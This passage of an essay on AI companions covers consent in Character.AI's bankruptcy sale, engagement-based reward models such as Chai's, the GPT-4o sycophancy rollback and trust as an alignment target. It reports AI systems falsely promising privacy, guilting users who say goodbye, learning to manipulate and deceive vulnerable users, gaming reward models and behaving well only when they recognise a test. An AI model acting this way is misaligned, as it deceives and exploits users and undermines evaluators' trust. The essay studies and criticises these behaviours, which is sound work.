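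The academic restriction prevents other researchers from checking how a team interpreted conversations that it isn't allowed to share. A reasonable compromise would be to let approved researchers read the transcripts on a secure system without taking copies, if participants had agreed to this.

### How a bond can weaken consent

A user accepts an app's terms before she has told the chatbot anything. Six months later, her stored messages may include a detailed account of her marriage. When she agreed to their storage, she did not know what she would write and had no feelings about the chatbot that might influence her.

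People tend to tell a partner more when they trust it. In the month-long trial by Kirk's team, participants with a warm chatbot felt slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those with a cold one. A company can obtain more private information by making its chatbot warmer, without doing anything to deserve more trust with the data. Rauh and colleagues noticed that some entries in the "diary" of Replika's character seemed to encourage users to disclose more.

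Kentucky similarly alleges in a lawsuit that Character.AI "induces users into divulging their most private thoughts and emotions", according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. But people may also confide in a chatbot simply because they want to talk.

The chatbot can also contradict the terms. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI character that posed as a therapist, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Bryan Jones, 2026) quotes this reply from a notice that state attorneys general filed with the bankruptcy court. The promise was false because the company stored every conversation on its servers. One test can't show how often characters made such promises, but it shows how a user could be misled even if the privacy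 policy was accurate. Someone who had come to trust the character might well believe it over a policy she had read months earlier or never read.

Attachment also makes it harder to refuse. If a company changes its terms and users must accept them or leave, a user who is attached to her companion has to give it up to protect her data. Many of the Replika users surveyed after the app removed erotic role-play expected to mourn their companion if they lost it.

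People who are attached to an AI can still give valid consent. People make sensible decisions about friends and partners they love, and some users would gladly let researchers read their chats. But a company can only find out what a user really wants if it lets her refuse the research and keep the companion.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy has tested what happens to users' consent when a company fails. Character.AI filed in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). In November it chose a $10 million opening bid for its app and most of its other assets from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day.

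Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret until the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Users' conversations therefore nearly passed to an owner they could not identify.

anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer users' data. But the company had also told users in the policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". A US Justice Department official and a group of states asked for an independent ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy. The judge encouraged the company to consider appointing one but did not require it.

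Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed in November. The sale depended on a court order approving the transfer of chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent and privacy, but these would expire when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about how it would treat the data afterwards.

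Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 23 November to the sale of Character.AI chats, which they said came from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that they asked the court to exclude at least children's conversations and other sensitive information.

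An individual user had a much harder time objecting. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), posted on 5 November, gave people until 18 November to file a written objection with the Delaware court, following bankruptcy rules. They also had to send it to several parties, including lawyers for Character.AI and for Disney, which was bidding for some of the technology. Few people would hire a lawyer to do this. By contrast, a player in the *Honor of Kings* experiments only had to contact the game provider to ask for deletion.

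### What happened to the data

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults' data will move to the new owner with the app, but under-18s' accounts and associated data will not. The sale still needs approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

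Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It points out that the new owner will keep running the service and users need their chat histories to continue without interruption. This is a serious argument, given how upset people were when Replika changed and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. For someone attached to a character, deleting the history to protect her privacy could feel like losing the companion.

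The company could have continued the service without transferring everyone's chats. It could have asked each adult to choose between transfer and deletion, and deleted the data of people who had already left and did not reply. Users who wanted to keep their companions could have kept them by choosing transfer. The buyer would have received fewer conversations, but all from people who had agreed. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but users would be safer if the court made that commitment binding.

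Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, but its effect depends on whether the company knows which users are minors. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult may be counted as an adult. Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, notes that in 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This limited what the company could collect from them afterwards but did not remove their older chats.

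The sale also includes the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained them on children's conversations, leaving their accounts out of the sale will not remove what the models learned. Kentucky's lawsuit accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model and of failing to obtain parental consent, according to a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. No court has yet established whether this is true. Jones argues that the bankruptcy court should find out how the company built the models before allowing their sale.

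### Why the bid does not price the data

We can learn very little about the value of a person's conversations from the winning bid of $32 million. Excluding the minors' accounts reduces the 21 million US accounts to about 19 million, so the bid comes to roughly $1.70 an account.

Smirks and Pangs was also bidding for the brand, the website, the mobile apps, the AI models and 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure. Only $24.7 million of the bid was cash. The buyer may also have to cover heavy losses before the service makes money, which would lower what it was willing to pay even if it valued the chats highly.

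The same bidder had opened at $10 million, when the states understood the deal to include minors' chats, and eventually offered more than three times as much without them. Competition from other bidders may explain the increase better than any change in the value of the conversations. In the same auction, Disney won a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. It received neither the app nor the users' chats, so buyers were willing to pay for other parts of the business.

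To estimate what the chats added, the company would have had to ask the same bidders for two prices, one with the chat histories and one without. Even then, the difference would reflect both the value of the chats for training AI and how many users would leave if their companions forgot them.

### Questions to ask about a study

These questions can help a reader judge whether a study treats its participants fairly. The questions about dependence and endings matter mainly when people spend weeks with a companion.

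- Did people agree to AI training separately from taking part? They should be able to join a study and refuse to let anyone train a model on their data, because deleting a conversation later does not remove what a model has learned from it. The form should also explain whether a company can use the data commercially and what will happen to it if that company is sold.
- Did the researchers ask again as people disclosed more? In a month-long trial, they could show participants their conversations each week and let them remove anything they regret sharing. Refusing should not cost people their payment or their access to the chatbot.
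- How did the study protect minors? Children need a parent's permission, but they should also agree themselves. Researchers have to settle beforehand whether parents may read the chats, and tell the child. The Illinois Attorney General also points out that, under US law, a company needs a parent's verified consent before it passes on the data of a child under 13.
- When would the researchers step in because someone was becoming dependent? They should write the rule before the study starts. For example, they might contact anyone who reports in two weekly surveys in a row that she has cancelled plans with friends to talk to the chatbot, and have a clinician outside the team decide whether she should continue. A button for reporting harm, like the one in Kirk's trial, is not enough.
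- Did the researchers plan the ending? People should know from the start when they will lose the chatbot, and have a chance to say goodbye and keep a copy of their conversations. In Kirk's trial, sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the final week, so researchers should contact participants again some weeks later. They also need a plan for an early ending, in case the money runs out or the company that supplies the model withdraws it.

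## Training AI on records of play and companionship

A company that has people's permission to train an AI on their matches or conversations still has to decide which moments in those records count as success. It might reward the AI when players have fun, when users keep talking or when they press a thumbs-up button. Each choice teaches the AI different behavior, sometimes behavior that neither the company nor its users wanted.

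### A video game for testing AI

In August 2022 a start-up called Encultured AI announced a video game in which people would play alongside experimental AI systems. The founders wanted to create safety tests for AI, such as whether a system can align its values with another agent's, and they thought these tests would be more useful if the other agent was a human being. According to *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 2* (2022), they first thought of paying people to take part, then decided to offer a service that people would want for its own sake. They compared six kinds of service, including these four:

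| Service | Can the company grow safely? | Good source of training data? | Geopolitically stabilising? | Allows tests of physical assistance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Yes | Tough | Yes | Yes |
| Therapy | Possibly | Tough | Unclear | No |
| Social media | Possibly | Yes | Not especially | No |
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Can be | Yes, in simulation |

The founders used "safely" to mean that they could follow market incentives and still serve their goals. Healthcare was nearly their first choice, but privacy laws made its data hard to get, and therapy had the same problem.

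Data that are easy to get may also be less informative. The law protects medical records because they concern things that matter a great deal to people, and an AI most needs to understand what people want when it deals with those things. A player who lets an AI ration food in a virtual village reveals little about how she would want an AI to advise her on her mother's cancer treatment.

*Announcing Encultured AI* (2022) calls fun "a pretty good target for us to optimize". The company's founders reasoned that players pay for what they find fun, so people probably enjoy a game that is growing. If an experimental AI joined and ruined the fun, by wrecking what players had built or by changing the game's culture for the worse, developers would have good reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. The company hoped to later challenge leading AI labs to make their systems play in ways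 that humans would endorse.

A commenter on the earlier post objected that game companies have an incentive to make games as addictive as they can without putting people off. This weakens the argument from payment, since people also pay for things they find hard to stop using. Kirk's distinction between liking and wanting applies here because a player may keep returning to a game she no longer enjoys much.

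Another commenter pointed out that a capable AI might realise it was in a game, and its good behaviour there would then reveal little about how it would act elsewhere. Ordinary players would make no effort to hide from the AI that it was in a game. Limiting the game to a few experts would make this easier to hide but would produce much less data.

This objection means that the challenge to the labs could not have shown that a system was safe, because an AI that plays well may only have recognised the test. The challenge could still have shown that a system can behave badly, because ruining a game is bad behaviour whether or not the AI knew it was being tested.

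Encultured later moved into healthcare. Andrew Critch, its chief executive, explains why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He had been working on the risks of many interacting AI systems through video game environments that included caretaking relationships. He fears that an automated economy could gradually stop serving people, and he wants to strengthen the industries that care for them. He also thinks healthcare is a good place to work out what alignment means, because an AI there has to help people while respecting their autonomy and informed consent. Encultured AI's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare* confirms the move, naming Encultured as the parent company of two services, HealthcareAgents and BayesMed.

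Critch's reasons for the change of direction concern the economy and healthcare, not anything players did in a game, so the change is not evidence against fun as a target. However, it left the idea without the large public test the founders had planned.

### How Chai turned messages into a reward

Companion apps have tried something similar on a large scale, rewarding chatbots for continued conversation instead of fun. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how Chai Research did this for its app in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They assumed that users who find a chatbot's responses captivating will talk for longer and come back on other days. Their models are now very old, but the method is a clear example of how a record of conversation can become a reward.

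Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They had trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then left the chatbot unchanged and trained a smaller model, GPT-2, as the reward model.

The reward model learned from a collection of 50 million partial conversations. Each one ended with a response from the chatbot and came with the number of messages the user sent afterwards, so a conversation with six responses appeared six times. A response counted as engaging if at least K user messages followed it. When a user sends T messages and gets T responses, T − i messages follow response number i, so the label is

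1 if T − i ≥ K, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a user sends six messages, gets six responses, and K is 2. In this invented conversation, she says in her fourth message that she is going to bed:

| Response | What the chatbot does | User messages that follow | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about her day | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | Sympathises about her boss | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | Makes a joke | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Complains that she always leaves when it needs her | 2 | 1 |
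| 5 | Asks whether she still cares | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Sulks | 0 | 0 |

The guilt-inducing fourth response gets a good label because she writes twice more, once to apologise and once to insist that she has to go. If the chatbot had wished her good night, she would probably have closed the app. The conversation would then have had four responses, labelled 1, 1, 0, 0, with the zeros going to the joke she had enjoyed and the kind reply that followed it.

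The rule labels the last K responses of every conversation as bad, whether the user left annoyed or went to sleep happy.

Once trained, the reward model estimated the probability that a new response would get the good label, given the recent conversation. At each turn the chatbot wrote N candidates, usually four, and the app showed the user only the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. For example, if the reward model scores three friendly farewells at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 after the user's goodbye, and a complaint about being abandoned at 0.45, the user sees the complaint. This happens even though the chatbot itself has had no further training and three of its four candidates were harmless.

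De Freitas's experiment on manipulative farewells suggests that such a difference in scores is realistic. A neutral goodbye drew an average of only 0.23 further messages, while the needy reply drew about four times as many. At the neutral average, at most about one goodbye in nine could have been followed by two messages.

The example shows that the labels would reward a guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye if the chatbot wrote one. It doesn't prove that Chai's reward model encouraged guilt. Irvine and colleagues did not examine goodbyes, and their training data may have included too few for the model to learn the pattern. In De Freitas's later audit, Chai also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps where he found any.

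### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai tested its reward models on live users, giving some the responses the models selected and others the chatbot's ordinary responses. The paper's summary reports that selection made conversations up to 70% longer and increased retention by more than 30%. Retention here means the share of new users still using the app 30 days after their first conversation. The increase is relative, so a 30% increase would raise retention from 10% to 13%.

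Gains in length were smaller in the individual experiments. The best reward model that predicted continuation made conversations 51% longer when it chose among four candidates. Raising the number of candidates from four to 16 added another 14%, and the two gains together would come to roughly 70%. The researchers usually kept to four because generating more responses cost more and made users wait. Some of the paper's figures are missing and marked with an X, so its exact numbers deserve less confidence than the general result.

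According to the summary, the longer conversations led to higher retention, but the results don't really support this. In one month-long experiment, the researchers compared three reward models with the ordinary chatbot. One predicted whether the user would continue, another whether she would accept the response without pressing "retry" to get a different one, and the third whether she would do both.

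| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The model that increased conversation length the most had the smallest benefit for retention. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ranking could change, but developers can't assume that longer conversations will bring users back the following month. Users press "retry" when they dislike a particular response, and avoiding such responses seems to have mattered more to whether they returned than lengthening conversations did.

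Users gave four stars, the highest score, to 84% of the responses they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars hardly changed conversation length, while models trained to avoid the lowest ratings increased it by 9% to 10%. Perhaps most people give four stars out of habit or politeness, which would make a low rating much more informative than a high one.

Conversation length also depends on factors unrelated to what the chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed each response by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Even retention, the most demanding of Chai's measures, cannot show whether a user comes back because the companion helps her or because she feels guilty about leaving it.

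### When people know they are training an AI

Chai's users chatted for their own reasons, and the labels treat their messages as natural behaviour. People may act differently if they know an AI will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023) using the Ultimatum Game, in which a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing.

Participants responded to 24 offers from a pot of $10, half apparently from an AI and half from other people. The researchers counted offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and offers of $4 to $6 as fair. At the end, they picked one round at random and paid each participant 5% of what they had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost a participant 15 cents, and only if that round was picked.

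In the first experiment, about half of the 213 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and a short message reminded them in every round. This group rejected unfair offers more often than the others, but accepted fair ones at about the same rate.

Participants training the AI could have been trying to improve their own future offers, so the researchers added another group in a second experiment with more than 330 people. This group learned that only other people would meet the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet it themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who didn't know of any training. Self-interest therefore doesn't seem to explain the increase in rejections.

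*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI to be fair. When participants returned and learned that their choices would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers think the behaviour had become a habit.

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool suggests that people may not have been thinking about the AI's future at all, and that the experiment may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The webcam picture in the 2023 experiments is another possible cause, because only people training the AI saw it and it may have made them feel watched. To rule this out,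 the researchers could show everyone the same picture and tell some that the recording would be deleted.

People have a right to know that a company will train an AI on their choices, but telling them may change those choices. Treiman and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume people behave during training as they normally would.

Whether this change is a bias depends on what the AI is supposed to learn. Suppose that people who know nothing about training accept an offer of $3 80% of the time and an offer of $4 90% of the time. An AI designed to keep as much of the $10 as possible would average $5.60 by offering $3 and $5.40 by offering $4, so it offers $3. If people who know they are training the AI accept only 65% of the $3 offers, offering $3 would average $4.55, so the AI offers $4.

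This second AI wrongly predicts how people behave when nothing is learning from them, and the error costs it 20 cents a game on average. For a developer who wants an accurate model of everyday bargaining, the new data are biased. But the players got what they wanted, since the AI now makes fairer offers. If the developer wants to know how an AI ought to divide money with people, the players answered directly by rejecting offers. Ordinary play is harder to interpret on this point, because someone who accepts $3 may consider the offer unfair and still prefer it to nothing.

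There are good reasons not to treat behaviour during training as people's true values. Fairness cost little in this game, and someone who gives up 15 cents to teach an AI fairness might not give up $150. People also disagree about what is fair in matters more complicated than a split of $10, such as who should get a donated kidney. And some people teach an AI harmful things. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Some users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

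A careful developer could collect both kinds of data, with consent for each. The same people would play one session that the developer promises not to use for training and another that it will use. The difference between the sessions would show what the players wanted to teach the AI. The session not used for training would have to come first, because habits from the other could carry over.

Nobody in these experiments had a relationship with the AI. A user who knows that her messages will train her AI companion might leave out private matters, which would remove some of the most important conversations from the data. She might also praise replies she didn't much like, to protect the personality she is attached to. Both are guesses, but a developer should test them before applying Treiman's results to companions.

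### When a thumbs-up misled OpenAI

A rating button avoids some of this uncertainty, because someone who presses it is deliberately judging the response. But these judgements can also mislead, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

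OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this could happen. The company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

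A small calculation shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. These are the combined scores under two invented sets of weights:

| Weight on main signal and ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
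| 60% and 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Nobody has changed what the main signal rewards, but training now favours flattery because the ratings count for more.

Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company did not require a test for sycophancy before release, its other evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI went ahead because of these positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

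The trial with users was a poor test for flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had used in training. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and also score well on a test based on those ratings. The testers were judging something other than user approval, so their doubts, though vague, deserved more weight than the trial results suggested.

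OpenAI's account does not prove that the ratings caused the problem, and the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed memory and how recent the model's data were, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removed only the new ratings signal to measure how much of the sycophancy it caused.

Experiments show that this kind of training can produce worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

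Real people may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, or may complain more. But the result shows a weakness in judging an update by its average rating. In a trial with 10,000 users, a model could manipulate 200 of them and still get an excellent average rating, because it treated the other 9,800 well and the 200 might also rate it highly.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it would treat faults of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics look good. It also acknowledged that many more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. Flattery can do these users the most damage, and they may also find it hardest to recognise.

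### Looking for better signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Like Chai, Meta was trying to increase engagement, but it relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses and chose the more engaging one. The researchers filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long or cheerful responses.

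They trained models to predict what users would do, including whether someone would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but found this behaviour too noisy to be the main reward. They used these two predictions only to help select training examples, and they consider it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

Their twelfth version shows how a reward model can fail even by its own standard. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored the new version above the previous one 71% of the time, an unusually high rate. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the rate was only 44%. When Meta released this version to some users, their usage fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to score well with the reward model without becoming more engaging to people. The researchers now treat a rate above 65%, or a large difference between the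 two sets of conversations, as a warning.

This safeguard makes the reward model better at predicting engagement, but it doesn't protect users when engagement itself is bad for them. The annotators judged how engaging a response was, and each trial lasted seven days, too short to detect the kind of fading appeal that Kirk found over four weeks.

Other researchers are trying to interpret users' behaviour more carefully. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two problems with learning from actions such as copying a response. First, a user who doesn't copy a response may still be satisfied with it, so the data contain no clear failures. Second, some responses are more likely to prompt an action than others, regardless of their quality. Users are more likely to copy a recipe, for example, than a few words of comfort after a funeral, so a model that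 ignored this difference would undervalue the comfort.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) used signals that people give unintentionally, their mouse and eye movements while reading responses, to predict which responses they preferred. Both were more useful than the length of the response, which is often the strongest clue in ordinary reward models. Such signals are harder to adjust deliberately, so they might avoid some of the effect that Treiman found. But they would also require companies to monitor people's eyes, and a user who can't easily control what she reveals has less say over what the AI learns from her. Close reading may also be a sign of worry, since someone might read a cruel message from her companion more closely than a kind one.

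What people write after a disappointing response may be a better guide. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that when a user steps in to correct an AI, she is usually trying to get a response that she will like more. If R is her satisfaction with a response, the assumption is that, on average,

R(next response) − R(previous response) > 0

The researchers test this assumption because the AI may misunderstand the correction, or the user may only be moving on to the next part of the task or have changed her mind. The approach would still correct an obvious fault in Chai's labels. If a user tells her companion to stop mentioning her ex-husband, Chai's method would count her message as a sign of engagement, while *UPSHIFT* would treat it as evidence that she was unhappy with the last response.

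A developer can also reward an AI for ending conversations well. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) compares several rewards for a robot that talks to members of the public, including their ratings and "conversation closure". A similar reward for a companion could count a friendly, prompt goodbye as a success. The developer would have to define this reward carefully, because a chatbot could earn it by ending conversations too soon, including with someone who needed to talk.

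The most cautious advice comes from *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users while it works. It recommends trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result, learning nothing from unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. It also suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because someone may politely thank an assistant that was no help.

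These rules suit an AI that books flights, because the user soon finds out whether the booking worked, but they would exclude much of the feedback that a companion gets. A user who gives a thumbs-up to advice about her marriage knows that she liked reading it, but she can't yet know whether it was good advice. The developer could ask her again after three months, when she has had time to act on it. She could then judge how things turned out, but she still wouldn't know what would have happened if she had ignored the advice.

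## Whether human trust can serve as an alignment target

Messages, ratings and return visits are indirect signs of what people think of an AI, so a developer might prefer to target trust itself. She could try to make people trust the AI as much as possible, or to make their trust match how trustworthy the AI is. She could also measure the AI's trustworthiness directly, regardless of how much its users trust it.

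An invented example shows how these targets lead to different choices. In a cooperative game, an ally advises the player which of two bridges to cross, and only one is safe. The percentages here cover only cases in which the player had favoured the bridge the ally did not recommend, because her choice in those cases shows whether she follows the ally. Ally A is right in 90% of these cases, but players trust it enough to follow it in only 60%. Ally B is right in 60%, and players follow it in 85%. Ally C is right in 50%, and players follow it in 50%.

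| Ally | Advice that is right | Advice that players follow | Gap | Safe crossings | Safe crossings if players always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | −30 points | 58% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 85% | +25 points | 57% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The figures for safe crossings hold only if players can't tell right advice from wrong. With ally A, a player crosses safely when she follows right advice (60% × 90% = 54%) or ignores wrong advice (40% × 10% = 4%).

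### More trust

A developer who maximises trust would choose ally B, although A gives much better advice. Raising trust does address a real problem, since good advice doesn't help players who ignore it. Players with ally A cross safely 58% of the time, but could do so 90% of the time if they followed all of its advice. Extra trust helps little when the advice is poor, however. If players followed all of B's advice, their safe crossings would rise from 57% to only 60%, and with C they would not rise at all.

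A developer can also raise trust without improving the advice. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that AI agents can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy whether or not they are competent. If B had a more confident voice, players might follow it 95% of the time even though its advice was as poor as before.

High trust can also weaken the safeguard of users checking the AI. *Trust or Check?* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which users decide whether to keep checking an AI and developers decide whether to make it safe. Checking takes effort, and trust means checking less. In the long run, the model settles into one of three states: people avoid unsafe AI, people widely use unsafe AI, or people widely use safe AI. If real markets work this way, no one can tell from widespread trust whether the AI is safe.

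### Calibrated trust

If the developer minimised the gap between trust and trustworthiness, as in Ding's measure, she would still prefer B to A, because B's gap is 25 points and A's is 30. She would like C best because its gap is zero, even though C performs no better than a coin toss.

She could even close A's gap by making A less accurate. If its accuracy fell to 60%, it would match players' trust, but their safe crossings would drop from 58% to 52%.

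The gap also doesn't measure which advice people follow. Suppose C is always right by day and always wrong at night, and half of the crossings happen at night. A player who follows C only by day always crosses safely, while one who follows it at random half the time crosses safely half the time. The gap is zero for both players. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues make a similar point in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) about a model with 50% accuracy. If an explanation shows users where the model tends to be right, they can reasonably trust it in those cases, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

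*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI for lawyers, turns this case-by-case judgement into two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The player who follows C only by day scores 100% on both. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly argues that people need to recognise when a system is reliable, and that changing their average trust is not enough.

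Even these rates don't show how good the ally is. An ally that was wrong nine times out of ten would score 100% on both if players followed the one good piece of advice in ten and ignored the rest. A usable target would have to combine both rates with the ally's accuracy and how serious each mistake is.

The 30-point gap for A also doesn't show whether players are too cautious or someone has overestimated A's accuracy. Ding and colleagues suggest letting people choose between options whose quality researchers know from another source, so that choosing the worse option is clearly the person's mistake. This requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on trust.

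### Trustworthiness measured separately

A developer who ranks the allies by accuracy chooses A. The main advantage of measuring trustworthiness independently of users' feelings is that a friendlier voice can't improve an ally's accuracy score.

Assessing a real system takes more than one number. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) rates how thoroughly developers have established an AI's trustworthiness for a particular task, using four levels for each of five dimensions: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. At the lowest level for performance, nobody knows how well the system does the task. At the highest level, developers have also measured how well people do with its help. A high level means developers understand the performance well, even if it is poor. Ally C could reach the top level after thorough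 testing, so the developer would still have to look at its accuracy.

Ignoring users can also make them less safe. If players followed A less than about 59% of the time, they would cross safely less often with A than with B. The developer should then find out why players ignore A and show them its record, instead of switching to B.

Companions have no obvious equivalent of accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust as a belief that an AI will keep to a "contract", a particular commitment about how it will behave, and they want developers to state these commitments openly. Although no test can show that a companion is a good friend, testers can check whether it remembers what it claims to remember, admits that it is an AI and lets people leave without pleading. The Character.AI character that falsely promised to keep users' words private failed such a check. A companion could still keep all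 its commitments and leave its user worse off.

### Trust for the right reason

People can trust a good AI ally for a bad reason. If players follow it because it has an attractive map, they may keep following it after an update ruins its advice. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the AI's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise, even if the AI deserves it. A gap of zero between measured trust and trustworthiness can't show that trust is warranted, because the two may match by coincidence.

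Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether trust is warranted, meaning that the AI's actual reliability causes it. They would measure people's trust, change how reliable the AI is, and measure their trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Participants must have something to lose, because trust requires risk under this definition.

Researchers could secretly reduce ally B's accuracy from 60% to 30% for a randomly chosen half of its players and leave it unchanged for the rest. If players with the less accurate ally still follow it 85% of the time, their trust must depend on something other than accuracy, such as B's confident voice. If they follow it only 50% of the time, much of their trust was warranted. The unchanged group would show whether trust was falling anyway.

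A small change in trust is harder to interpret, because people may not have noticed the difference. In Ding's study, the estimate of participants' trust did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws that observers planted in the chatbot's answers. Some flaws may have been too subtle, and the study was small. The students with the misleading advisor did respond to its record, though less than they should have. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which an AI's stated and observed accuracy both affected trust much more than the confidence score attached to each prediction.

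Researchers should also try the reverse, changing an ally's manner while keeping its advice the same. Kirk's month-long trial came close to this with companions. Warmth made people feel better understood but didn't make the chatbots seem more helpful.

It would be wrong to secretly give worse advice to people who confide in a companion about a divorce. A safer experiment would improve the companion for a random half of its users and test whether their trust rises.

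Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly calls for human trust in AI that is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". Only experiments like those above could show whether people's trust in Claude meets this aim.

Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust doesn't cover trust in the company behind an AI, which they class as trust between people. That is a large omission for companions, since a company can change a companion overnight or sell it.

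### When a relationship changes the judge

Players who cross a bridge want the same thing before and after they meet their ally. Suppose a company turns ally B into a companion. A man who has just moved to a new city starts talking to B because he wants the confidence to make friends. Six months later, he would rather stay at home and talk to B, and he rates it highly. B gives him what he wants now, but it has failed to give him what he wanted in the first week.

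*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that relationships create this problem for alignment in general. Developers need to know people's goals and how well people think the AI meets them. Most methods assume that both are stable and independent of the AI, but a relationship can change both. The man's goals have shifted, and his affection for B may lead him to judge B more leniently. "Socioaffective alignment" is the paper's term for aligning an AI with people's goals while taking this mutual influence into account.

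They also warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape what people want and perceive. This gets the AI a short-term reward, such as longer conversations, but harms people's long-term wellbeing. It can happen without anyone intending it. If training rewards B when the man returns, and he returns more often after B has belittled his new colleagues, training will favour belittling them.

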